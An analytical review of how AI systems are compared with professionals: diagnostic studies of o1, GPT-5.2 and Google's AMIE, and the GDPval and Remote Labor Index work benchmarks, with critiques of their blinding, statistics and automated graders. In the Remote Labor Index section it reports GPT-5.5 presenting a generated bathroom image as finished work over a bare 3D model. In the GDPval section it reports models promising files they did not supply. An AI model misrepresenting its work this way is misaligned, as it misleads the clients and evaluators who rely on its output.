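OpenAI had already replaced o1 by the time the article appeared. Brodeur and colleagues expected newer models to do as well or better, which is plausible, but their data cannot confirm it. Mehandru and colleagues see this delay as a general weakness of studies with human judges, which take so long that the model is out of date by publication. In Microsoft's more recent *Science* paper, published in October 2026, MAI-DxO also did better than physicians on emergency cases.

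As an alternative, Mehandru and colleagues built an automated test from nearly 4,000 emergency visits to an academic hospital. They ran eight models on it, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best, GPT-5.2 in its "thinking" mode, matched the exact billing code of the final diagnosis in 39.9% of visits and the broader category of disease in 45.1%. These scores are far below o1's 81.6% at admission, but they do not mean that GPT-5.2 is worse. It had to match a code, whereas o1 could offer five diagnoses and get credit if one was very close.

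The automated test also covers the decisions that critics found missing from the Boston experiment. The best scores were 63.2% for matching the recorded urgency of a case and 71.5% for matching the recorded decision about where the patient should go next. No physicians attempted the same tasks from the same records, so it is hard to know whether 71.5% is good. The recorded decisions may also not always have been right.

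*Diagnosing Before the Answer* did include physicians, and it counted dangerous misses, as Panthagani had recommended. The four emergency physicians missed fewer dangerous diagnoses than four of the models but had the highest costs. The models' mistakes tended to come from giving a single test result more weight than the patient's history.

Mehandru and colleagues found that the models did much worse with less urgent patients whom the hospital had sent home than with sicker patients it had admitted. They describe this as a tendency to overtriage, or to treat people as sicker than they are. The Boston experiment could not have detected such a tendency in o1, because its sample included no patients who had been sent home.

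## AMIE's consultations with actors and with clinic patients

The models in the Boston emergency department experiment read records that doctors and nurses had already written. AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system from Google, gets its information by questioning the patient. Researchers compared it with primary care physicians in simulated consultations and later at a working clinic. AMIE scored clearly higher in the simulations. At the clinic it had no overall advantage, and the judges rated the physicians' plans better on cost and practicality.

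### Text consultations with actors

Medical schools often test students on actors who have learned a patient's story. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, used this method with 159 stories from Canada, India and the UK. For each story, one of 20 actors held two text chats, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without knowing which was which. AMIE and the physicians had instructions not to reveal whether they were human. After a chat of up to 20 minutes, AMIE and the physician each submitted a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses and recommendations for tests, treatment and follow-up.

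Three specialists from the relevant specialty and region, drawn from a panel of 33, assessed each case. They read the transcripts and answers blind, but were given the correct diagnosis. They rated AMIE significantly higher on 30 of 32 criteria, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in whether the two sides had invented facts or had referred patients appropriately for in-person or video care.

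AMIE's wins on 30 of 32 criteria are less decisive than they sound, because most of the criteria concerned communication and empathy, and a pleasant manner could raise many of those scores at once. AMIE's messages were also longer and better structured than the physicians', which Tu and colleagues concede may have made it seem to spend more time on each patient. The studies of forum replies had the same problem.

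The diagnoses are stronger evidence. The physicians listed about five possible diagnoses on average and AMIE listed ten, but AMIE also did better when only the first diagnosis counted, so its lead was not due to longer lists. The researchers then had AMIE diagnose the patients from the physicians' chats. According to an automatic grader, AMIE was about as accurate with these chats as with its own, and more accurate than the physicians. The physicians had evidently asked good enough questions, but AMIE made better use of the answers.

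### Typing, speaking and video

The format may have disadvantaged the physicians, who rarely interview patients by live text chat. They had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated chats. They also couldn't see or hear the patient. Tu and colleagues acknowledge all this and say that their study does not represent usual practice, even in telemedicine.

A later study gives some idea of how much the format mattered. In August 2026, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, introduced a version of AMIE that talks to patients on a video call. In a pilot with 20 scenarios, AMIE and physicians each consulted by text, by voice and by video, and a language model graded them against a checklist for each case:

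| | Text | Voice | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, whole checklist | 72.4% | 73.7% | 79.7% |
| Physicians, whole checklist | 55.6% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| AMIE, history-taking only | 78.3% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Physicians, history-taking only | 57.5% | 77.5% | 72.5% |

The physicians scored 13 points higher by video than by text, and AMIE scored seven points higher. In history-taking, the physicians trailed AMIE by 21 points when they typed and by less than one when they spoke. These results support the objection to using text, although 20 scenarios give only rough figures. Typing does not explain all of AMIE's lead, since the physicians still scored about 11 points lower by video.

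The main study used 100 new scenarios and 15 actors to compare AMIE by video, AMIE by text and ten physicians by video. The judges were a separate panel of 20 primary care physicians. For each scenario, one judge scored all three consultations in random order on a 20-point checklist. AMIE scored 83% by video and 75% by text, and the physicians scored 68%. AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91% of cases and the physicians' in 77%. The correct diagnosis was among AMIE's first three in 98% of cases and among the physicians' first three in 90%, but this difference was not significant.

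The widest gap was in observing and examining the patient, where AMIE scored 74% and the physicians 47%. AMIE regularly talked patients through physical tests on camera, while the physicians relied more on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were following habits from in-person practice, where the examination comes later, and say more research is needed on whether these tests are worth the patient's time. On a checklist that gives points for an examination, whoever performs it scores higher, even if it would not change the diagnosis. But AMIE also led by eight to 17 points in the other four categories.

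The judges in this study were only partly blinded. Nobody told them the source of a consultation, but they watched recordings in which AMIE's synthetic voice was recognisable. AMIE had no face on screen, so the physicians had to keep their cameras off, which removed one clue but may have made it harder to build rapport. Even so, the actors tended to favour the physicians on rapport and partnership, though not significantly. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) had already noted that blinding would be much harder with sound and pictures, and they kept to text when they tested AMIE over three visits per patient. Text hides the machine fairly well but handicaps the physicians more than video does.

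### A hundred patients at a Boston clinic

In the clinic study, the clinicians worked in their normal way. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues ran the study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that had supplied the emergency records, and reported it in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Patients with an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE by text up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history and then suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it.

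The clinic's staff received the transcript and a summary before they saw the patient. AMIE also wrote a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up, but the researchers did not show it to patients or clinicians. Of the 100 patients who completed a chat, 62 had appointments with fully trained physicians, 26 with physicians in training and 12 with nurse practitioners. Two patients missed their appointments, which left 98 for analysis.

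The study mainly tested whether such chats were safe and practical, with the comparison with clinicians as a secondary aim. The supervising physicians stopped none of the chats. They made remarks to three patients, in one case to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

Eight weeks after each visit, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined the patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was first on the list for 55.

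A panel of eight internists then judged the diagnoses and plans. Three of them rated each case, and the analysis used the median rating.

### Making the two sides look alike

AMIE usually listed more diagnoses than the clinicians, and a chatbot's plan reads differently from a doctor's note, so Brodeur and colleagues edited both. For each patient, they cut the longer list of diagnoses to the length of the shorter one.

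Gemini 2.5 Pro, the Google model that AMIE ran on for the first half of the study, then rewrote both management plans. It was instructed to make each plan sound as if the chatbot had written it, without adding or removing anything, and to fit it into a template with exactly two steps each for tests, treatment and follow-up. Each step had to be 10 to 20 words long.

These instructions can conflict. Suppose a clinician examines a patient with a strained back, orders no tests and recommends ibuprofen. The template calls for two diagnostic steps and two treatments, so the model must pad the plan or break the template. If AMIE has proposed five tests, the model must fit them into two short sentences or drop some. A judge can't then tell that one plan was brief and the other long, although either could be a real fault in a clinic.

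Cutting the lists has a similar drawback. The final diagnosis was among AMIE's first seven suggestions for 90% of patients, but among its first two for only 69%. If a clinician named two possibilities, the judges saw only AMIE's first two. This hurt AMIE when the right answer was further down, and helped it when the rest of the list was irrelevant. In either case, the judges did not assess the list that the patient had seen. The GDPval researchers avoided this problem by leaving style and content unchanged.

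The researchers report checking 270 edited outputs by hand, but their published results cover 30 of AMIE's and 30 of the clinicians'. Reviewers flagged one addition and two changes as clinically significant in AMIE's outputs, and none in the clinicians'. If that rate held for all 98 patients, the editing would have made a clinically significant difference to between six and ten of AMIE's outputs, for better or worse.

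After the editing, the judges correctly identified the source in 59% of cases (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). They guessed in 84% of cases, and the 59% figure counts the rest as failures. About 70% of their guesses were right, and random guessing in the same cases would have given 42% overall. The editing made the source harder to recognise without fully hiding it. The judges also had clues other than style, since clinicians who had examined the patient could probably be more specific.

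### How the judges rated the plans

AMIE and the clinicians appeared about equal when judges compared their work side by side. The judges considered the lists of diagnoses equally good for 67 patients, the clinician's better for 18 and AMIE's better for 13. They considered the management plans equally good for 47 patients, the clinician's better for 26 and AMIE's better for 25.

The judges also rated each side separately on five-point scales, and here the clinicians were ahead on every question. The table counts patients for whom the rating was in the top two categories:

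| | AMIE, out of 98 | Clinicians, out of 98 | AMIE's difference in percentage points (rough 95% interval) | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of diagnoses | 81 | 90 | −9 (−18 to 0) | 0.6 |
| Appropriateness of plan | 81 | 92 | −11 (−20 to −2) | 0.1 |
| Safety of plan | 91 | 93 | −2 (−9 to 5) | 1.0 |
| Practicality of plan | 92 | 98 | −6 (−11 to −1) | 0.003 |
| Cost-effectiveness of plan | 83 | 95 | −12 (−20 to −4) | 0.004 |

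The intervals are rough calculations from the published counts and treat the two sides as independent samples. The p values come from tests on the full five-point ratings, so the two columns may not agree exactly.

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences only in practicality and cost-effectiveness. They think AMIE did worse on these because it could not examine patients or read their records, so it had to keep more possibilities open and propose more tests. This is plausible, and it means AMIE was at a disadvantage in one respect. The result also shows the value of asking about cost directly, since checklists like those used for o1-preview's management plans do not penalise unnecessary tests.

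### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the two sides were really equal. If the result is not significant, the two sides may be equal, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference. For example, AMIE received 11 fewer favourable ratings for appropriateness than the clinicians did, but the difference was not significant (reported p = 0.1).

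The researchers tested five questions and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p value by the number of tests, so that p value was probably about 0.02 before correction. The correction is a sensible guard against reporting a difference that does not exist, but it also makes it easier to conclude that two sides are similar.

A study meant to show that AMIE is no worse than clinicians needs a non-inferiority design. Before collecting data, the researchers choose a margin, the largest shortfall they would accept, and justify it on clinical grounds. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference in performance and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. Equivalence requires the interval to stay within the margin in both directions.

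Safety was AMIE's best result in the clinic, with an interval from nine points worse to five points better. AMIE would pass with a margin of ten points and fail with a margin of five, so researchers could get either result by choosing the margin after seeing the data. Ten points would also be a generous margin for safety, since it would allow up to ten more plans per 100 patients to fall short of a favourable rating. AMIE would fail on appropriateness with either margin.

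A smaller margin requires many more patients. If both sides would truly earn a favourable safety rating 94% of the time, a study would need roughly 350 patients for an 80% chance of passing with a five-point margin. A ten-point margin would need about 90. (These figures again treat the two sides as independent.)

More patients would not solve every problem. Anything that hides differences between the two sides makes a non-inferiority study more likely to succeed. Researchers looking for a difference have a reason to avoid this, because it makes their study less likely to succeed. A template that makes vague and precise plans look alike would help AMIE pass, and so would requiring the clinicians it is compared with to work in an unfamiliar way.

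Brodeur and colleagues call the two sides "similar" and do not claim non-inferiority. Other AMIE papers use the term more freely. Tu and colleagues used it for the criteria on which they had found no significant difference. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), which introduced a version of AMIE that can interpret images, describes the earlier results as "non-inferior or superior". Liévin and colleagues also call AMIE's management plans non-inferior, but they tested only for differences and set no margin. This hardly matters where AMIE was significantly ahead, as it was on the overall appropriateness of plans at the first visit (95% against 72%), but nobody has shown non-inferiority on the criteria without a significant difference.

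### Clinicians who had read AMIE's answer

For 35 of the 98 clinic patients, the final diagnosis was the treating clinician's presumption, unconfirmed by a test or a specialist's opinion. This is hard to avoid because many urgent complaints clear up before anyone confirms the cause, but it means that AMIE's accuracy score for these patients measures agreement with the clinician. Scoring the clinicians against those diagnoses would also be circular, and the study gives no accuracy figure for clinicians to compare with AMIE's 90%.

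The clinicians had also received AMIE's list. If AMIE suggested tendonitis and the clinician agreed and wrote it in the record, the internists might later adopt it as the final diagnosis. AMIE would then get credit for a diagnosis it may have influenced. Blinding the internists could not prevent this, because any influence on the record came before they reviewed it.

AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher when no test had confirmed the diagnosis, as one would expect if this was happening. However, the difference was not significant, and simple complaints that need no test would produce the same pattern. Accuracy was still high for the 46 patients whose diagnosis rested on a test, so this effect is unlikely to explain most of the 90%.

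The same overlap affects the comparison of plans. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 visits and had looked at AMIE's transcript or summary before 44 of them. In 25 of those 44, they said that reading it had definitely or probably changed what they did. So the judges were often comparing AMIE alone with a clinician who had AMIE's interview, an examination and the patient's records.

Brodeur and colleagues point out that reading the transcript favoured the clinicians. It also makes the two sides' lists more alike, since clinicians can adopt AMIE's suggestions, and this may explain some of the 67 ties. A cleaner design would withhold the transcript from a random half of the clinicians, or ask them to write down their own diagnoses before reading it.

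### Judges from inside the study

MYCIN's evaluators recruited all their judges from other institutions, but in AMIE's clinic study, the initials of all eight judges match those of co-authors. Some of the judges had also supervised AMIE's chats with patients, though they never judged a case they had supervised. They could have learned from supervising what AMIE tends to recommend, and rewriting the prose would not disguise those tendencies.

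The three internists who settled the final diagnoses also extracted the clinicians' diagnoses and plans from the medical records. A record may leave out advice that the clinician gave aloud, so the judges may not have seen the whole plan. Two of the three, Adam Rodman and Jacob Koshy, then scored AMIE's diagnostic accuracy with access to its transcripts. Google funded the study, and Rodman was a visiting researcher there for part of it. The judges rated the clinicians higher on cost and practicality, so they did not simply favour AMIE, but independent judges would have made the closer results more convincing.

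The judges also rated AMIE's conversations, almost always very favourably. The paper describes these judges as blinded, but the rating form asked how well "the AI" had done, and there were no clinicians' conversations to compare with AMIE's. The patients gave lower ratings than the judges on all four questions that both groups answered, including the one on empathy. The patients' ratings also tended to be lower than those of actors in earlier AMIE studies, and fewer than half of the patients thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors may rate too generously because they are not ill and have no private information at stake.

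### Which patients took part

The 100 completed chats were equivalent to about 7% of the practice's 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Participants had to have English as their primary language and use the clinic's online portal. They also had to own a computer, because the supervision did not work on a phone. People over 60 made more than half of the practice's urgent visits, but only 39% of participants were 50 or older. Conditions classed as rare or complex made up 8% of the study's cases and about 20% of the practice's.

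These patients were probably easier for a chatbot than the clinic's usual ones. The language requirement especially matters because Tu and colleagues had found in computer simulations that AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had low English literacy. The clinic study could not show whether that weakness remained.

The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and anyone seeking help for a mental health problem, and the clinic's staff had already screened out emergencies. None of the participants needed to go to an emergency department. The absence of safety stops in 100 chats is therefore reassuring only about ordinary complaints, and even for those the true rate could still be about 3%. The chats don't show whether AMIE would recognise a heart attack in a patient who had booked an appointment for indigestion.

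## Professional work products: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's GDPval extended blinded comparison from medicine to 44 occupations, including lawyers, film editors, order clerks and concierges. OpenAI presented the test in autumn 2025 as the next step after exam-style questions and programming benchmarks. That October, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index, in which judges compare AI work with freelance projects that people have completed.

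GPT-5.5 did much better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, from April 2026, reports that the model equalled or beat professionals in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that it had completed 6.3% of the Remote Labor Index's projects to a professional standard. The gap seems to come mostly from the kinds of work the two teams collected, and less from how people judged it.

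### How OpenAI chose the work

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. From each sector, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, up to a maximum of five. They had GPT-4o label each task on the US Department of Labor's list for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted for factors such as importance and frequency, were digital. Together, workers in the 44 selected occupations earn about $3 trillion a year.

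The list includes customer service representatives as well as lawyers because total earnings depend on both how many people do a job and how much they are paid. It also includes registered nurses, although their GDPval tasks can cover only the work they do at a computer.

The researchers then recruited professionals with at least four years in the occupation. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and fewer than 10% did. Those who passed had 14 years of experience on average. They wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task consisted of a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work, called the deliverable.

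At least three people reviewed each GDPval task, and five did on average. One reviewer came from the same occupation as the task and checked that it was typical and that a colleague could complete it with the information provided. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks for problems, such as a request that appeared to take only five minutes.

GDPval has 30 tasks per occupation, or 1,320 in all. OpenAI published five per occupation, and the main results come from these 220. The median task among them takes a professional five hours, and the range is half an hour to 100 hours.

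### One task from prompt to verdict

Patwardhan and colleagues give the example of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home there. The concierge has to write a guide that shows colleagues how to enter reservations for these stays, working from one Word file that lists the steps and another that contains screenshots. The guide must be a PDF that is complete, easy to follow, professionally branded and suitable for both print and screen.

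A professional has already produced one such PDF. The AI model gets the same request and the same two files and makes three attempts. Three graders from the occupation compare each attempt with the professional's PDF. They see the request, the files and the two unlabelled PDFs, choose the better PDF or declare a tie, and explain their choice in writing. Each model therefore receives nine verdicts on this task and 1,980 across the 220 tasks.

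Suppose one of the model's PDFs includes every step, but a screenshot runs off the page. The professional's PDF is plainer but legible, so the grader prefers it and the model loses. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties, so four wins, two ties and three losses would give it 67%.

### What ties do to the headline

In their first results, published in September 2025, Patwardhan and colleagues described the best models as approaching the quality of experts' work. The top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals' work and lost the other 52.4%.

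A win-or-tie rate of 50% is therefore not quite parity, although the researchers later drew a "parity line" there. If two equally good contestants tie 20% of the time, each wins 40% of the time and has a win-or-tie rate of 60%.

Ties can also change how far apart two models seem. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, give the split for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The last column below adds the rule that counts a tie as half a win:

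| | Wins | Ties | Wins or ties | Wins plus half of ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60% | 14% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting | 50% | 21% | 71% | 60.5% |

GPT-5.2 Pro leads by ten points on wins alone but by only three when ties count as wins. Brand and Burnham think the win-or-tie rate is more informative, because some tasks leave little room to improve on the professional's version. That is reasonable for a price quotation, where a second correct answer can hardly do better than tie. The choice of measure matters less when a model is far ahead of the professionals. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and lost 26%, so it beat them by any of these counts.

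### Why the first models lost

Patwardhan and colleagues categorized the graders' written reasons. Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok lost most often because they did not follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised files but did not supply them, or ignored data in the reference files. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly on formatting. Claude did particularly well on the appearance of its documents and slides, which may have helped it rank first.

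The researchers fixed some of these faults easily with a longer prompt, which told GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. The model itself had not changed, so a GDPval score evidently depends on the prompt as well as the model.

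The black squares could also have revealed to graders that a document came from GPT-5, just as frequent use of the first person could have revealed Claude. Patwardhan and colleagues report no blinding check. But a black square is also a real defect, so a grader would be right to mark a document down for it.

In follow-up grading of GPT-5's losing work, experts called about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic", including 3% "catastrophic". GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use and up to 2% were harmful or dangerously wrong. These shares exclude any bad work that won.

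### What a win rate is worth in working time

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimate how much time a professional would save by trying the model first. The professional checks the model's deliverable and, if it isn't good enough, does the task by hand. The public tasks take 404 minutes by hand on average and 109 minutes to check, and GPT-5 needs about four and a half minutes to do one. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, the professional has to redo 61% of the tasks, so the average time per task is:

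4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

That saves 44 minutes, or about 11%, although GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a person. On the same figures, using a model that wins fewer than about 28% of its comparisons takes longer than working without it. GPT-4o, which won 12.5%, would have slowed professionals down.

The estimate counts every losing deliverable as unusable, which is too pessimistic because graders called many of them acceptable. In other ways it is too optimistic, because it leaves out the damage a catastrophic mistake could do and assumes that the professional catches every bad deliverable. If a model's work were good enough 85% of the time, the formula would give about 175 minutes, and checking would take most of that time. Brand and Burnham likewise expect people to spend more of their time on verification as scores rise.

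### The automated grader and the later scores

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the automated grader's margin over chance was about three quarters of the human graders' margin.

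The automated grader also agreed less well with people on the work of OpenAI's stronger models. The researchers connect this with earlier evidence that language models favour their own output. They marked 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable, for reasons such as the grader's lack of internet access and its inability to run code other than Python. They still recommend using human experts to grade the work.

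GDPval scores have risen quickly. In February 2026, the best win-or-tie rate was GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%. In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI did not name the graders in its results table. Brand and Burnham had already noted that, for evaluations after the original study, OpenAI did not state how many judges it used.

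If professionals graded GPT-5.5 the same way as the first models, they preferred another professional's work only about one time in seven. The figure is less trustworthy if it came from the automated grader, especially because GPT-5.5 is an OpenAI model.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking that uses only AI judges. As Brand and Burnham described it in February, Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' work on the public GDPval tasks. No human work was involved, so the ranking cannot show how a model would do against a professional. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* had Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and a ten-point lead means an expected score of about 51%. Each rating has a margin of error of 25 points or more,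 so the three models are effectively tied.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) mostly bought work that freelancers had already done, instead of asking professionals to write tasks. They hired 358 freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace where the freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours. The freelancers sold them 550 old projects for an average of $41 each. After filtering these and adding some work from elsewhere, the researchers had 240 projects. Each consists of a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours, but a few very long ones raised the mean to 28.9 hours.

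One client asked a freelancer to redesign an apartment. The job required three versions of the bathroom (each with at least three rendered views), six furniture layouts, plans for lighting, electrics and floors, and a clean technical drawing made from a scanned plan. The freelancer spent 22 hours on it.

Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. Each reads the brief, looks at the freelancer's work and then examines the AI system's. The evaluator decides whether the AI's work falls short of what a reasonable client would accept, is acceptable and satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's does, or meets that standard and is also better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI gets either of the last two verdicts.

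The evaluators are not blinded. They see the freelancer's work as the "reference" and know that the other version came from an AI. Their training also covered common faults in AI work, such as nonsensical text in images. This training probably helped them find real defects, but it also gave them a reason to examine the AI's work more closely than the freelancer's.

To reduce unfairness, Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would and to forgive the AI for any minor flaw that the freelancer's version shared. Blinding would also have achieved little in 2025, when some AI systems delivered eight-second videos to clients who had asked for eight-minute ones. Blinding will matter more as the AI's work becomes harder to tell from a professional's.

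The researchers then rechecked every project that evaluators had passed, which could only lower the score. To look for errors in the other direction, two of them regraded a random sample of 50 projects and found no AI work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. Finding none in 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 5.8%. The best AI system scored only 2.5%, so errors at that upper limit would mean its true score was about 8%.

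### Why 94% agreement is less than it seems

The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed on 94.4% of their pass-or-fail verdicts, far more often than GDPval's graders. However, almost every project failed, so evaluators would agree very often by chance. If two evaluators each passed 4% of projects at random, they would agree about 92% of the time, and 94.4% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.27.

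Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves. When evaluators compared two AI versions of the same project, they agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance with three possible verdicts. They preferred opposite versions in only 5.9% of cases, and most of their disagreements were over whether to call a tie.

### From 2.5% to 21%

In the first results, Manus, a commercial AI agent, completed the most projects, at 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1%, GPT-5 1.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.8%. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. The successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and data retrieval, and included sound effects for a video game and a pair of Halloween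 advertisements.

In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety published results for three newer models: 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. According to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), US export controls had interrupted the testing after 218 of the 240 projects. The earlier figure corresponds to 35 passes out of 218 and the later one to 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently passed three of the remaining 22.

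By October, Scale Labs, Scale AI's benchmarking arm, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra at 20.83% and Fable 5.1 at 17.92%. The top two are one project apart out of 240. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes all the grading as manual and gives no confidence intervals. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is about 16% to 26%, so the order of the top three could easily be due to chance in which projects were included.

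Some of the rise since 2025 comes from giving the models more time and better tools. In the first round, a typical agent had an hour per project. By July 2026 it had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor when needed, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 already had longer time limits and more software but scored only about 4%, so those two changes alone cannot explain the later scores.

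### The judge that overrated new models

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for the index. It could open both versions of a project in real applications and decide whether a client would accept the AI's. The researchers adjusted its threshold so that its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, and then tried it on two newer models:

| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
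|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it overstated the newer ones' success by a factor of two to three. The apartment project suggests how this can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of the bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was bare and misshapen. Anyone who opened the 3D file could see the deception, but a judge that could not reliably operate the software might look only at the picture.

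This is a reason to be cautious about any GDPval score that an automated grader may have produced. Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often their grader agreed with people on 2025 models. A grader can do fairly well on that test and still score newer models too highly, because their mistakes are harder to spot. The two automated graders are different systems, so the error may differ in size.

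### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the work | Tasks that professionals based on their own jobs | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Video, 3D models, technical drawings, audio and graphics |
| Professional's median time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Judges | People from the same occupation | Trained evaluators and subject experts |
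| Work labelled as AI or human | No | Yes |
| Question to the judges | Which version is better, or do they tie? | Is the AI's version as good as the freelancer's, and would a reasonable client accept it? |
| Average time per verdict | Over an hour | 11 minutes |

The choice of tasks is probably the biggest cause of the gap. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which language models do well. The Remote Labor Index excludes content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, so AI may be able to do a larger share of all freelance work than of the projects in the index.

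The selection did not work entirely against the AI systems. Mazeika and colleagues excluded whole categories of work, not individual projects that a model had solved. They also left out tutoring, project management and other work that depends on dealing with people, which the systems might have done badly too.

The kinds of files matter for similar reasons. A model can write a memo directly, but to make an animated advertisement it has to operate several programs and watch the result. Many projects also have several parts, and one missing or broken part can make the whole project fail. The apartment brief required dozens of files, and the Center for AI Safety considers even Fable 5's version unfit to deliver as finished work.

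The Remote Labor Index's longer projects probably explain little of the difference between its results and GDPval's, because the evidence that length matters is mixed. On GDPval, win rates were highest for tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks grew longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall with the time a project had taken the freelancer, and may have risen slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly.

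The question put to the judges may even make GDPval the harsher test, although its scores are much higher. A GDPval grader can reject a usable document because the professional's is slightly better, as often happened with GPT-5's work. A Remote Labor Index evaluator, thinking as a client, has some reason to accept such work. But the index also requires the AI to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer did, so the two questions differ less than they seem to. To measure the effect of the question, researchers would have to judge the same work under both procedures, with and without labels.

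### Objections to both tests

Brand and Burnham mainly object that GDPval's tasks are too tidy. The prompt and files contain everything a worker needs, whereas an employee has to find the right information, ask what the boss meant and respond to criticism. They therefore think a high score would show that people can delegate tasks to AI, but not that AI can replace an occupation. They find the tidiness of the Remote Labor Index more realistic, because freelancers usually start with little background.

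Patwardhan and colleagues accept the point and tested part of it. They cut an early version of their prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. This confirms that the full prompts make the test easier for the model. Human professionals might also do worse with the short prompts, but the experiment did not test them.

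Judges may also reward surface polish. Brand and Burnham say too little is known about how either team got its judges to think like a paying customer. The written reasons from GDPval's judges are somewhat reassuring. When they preferred the professional's work, the most common reason was that the AI had failed to follow instructions. Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index had explicit instructions to take the client's view, but they spent only 11 minutes on a verdict. That is long enough to notice a truncated video, but perhaps not to find a wrong measurement in an architect's plan.

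Hindsight may also have raised later GDPval scores slightly. More than half of the tasks involve research, and about 5% assume a date that has since passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A newer model with web access can look up what happened, which the professional may not have been able to do. However, 5% of the tasks could account for only a small part of the rise from 47.6% to 84.9%.

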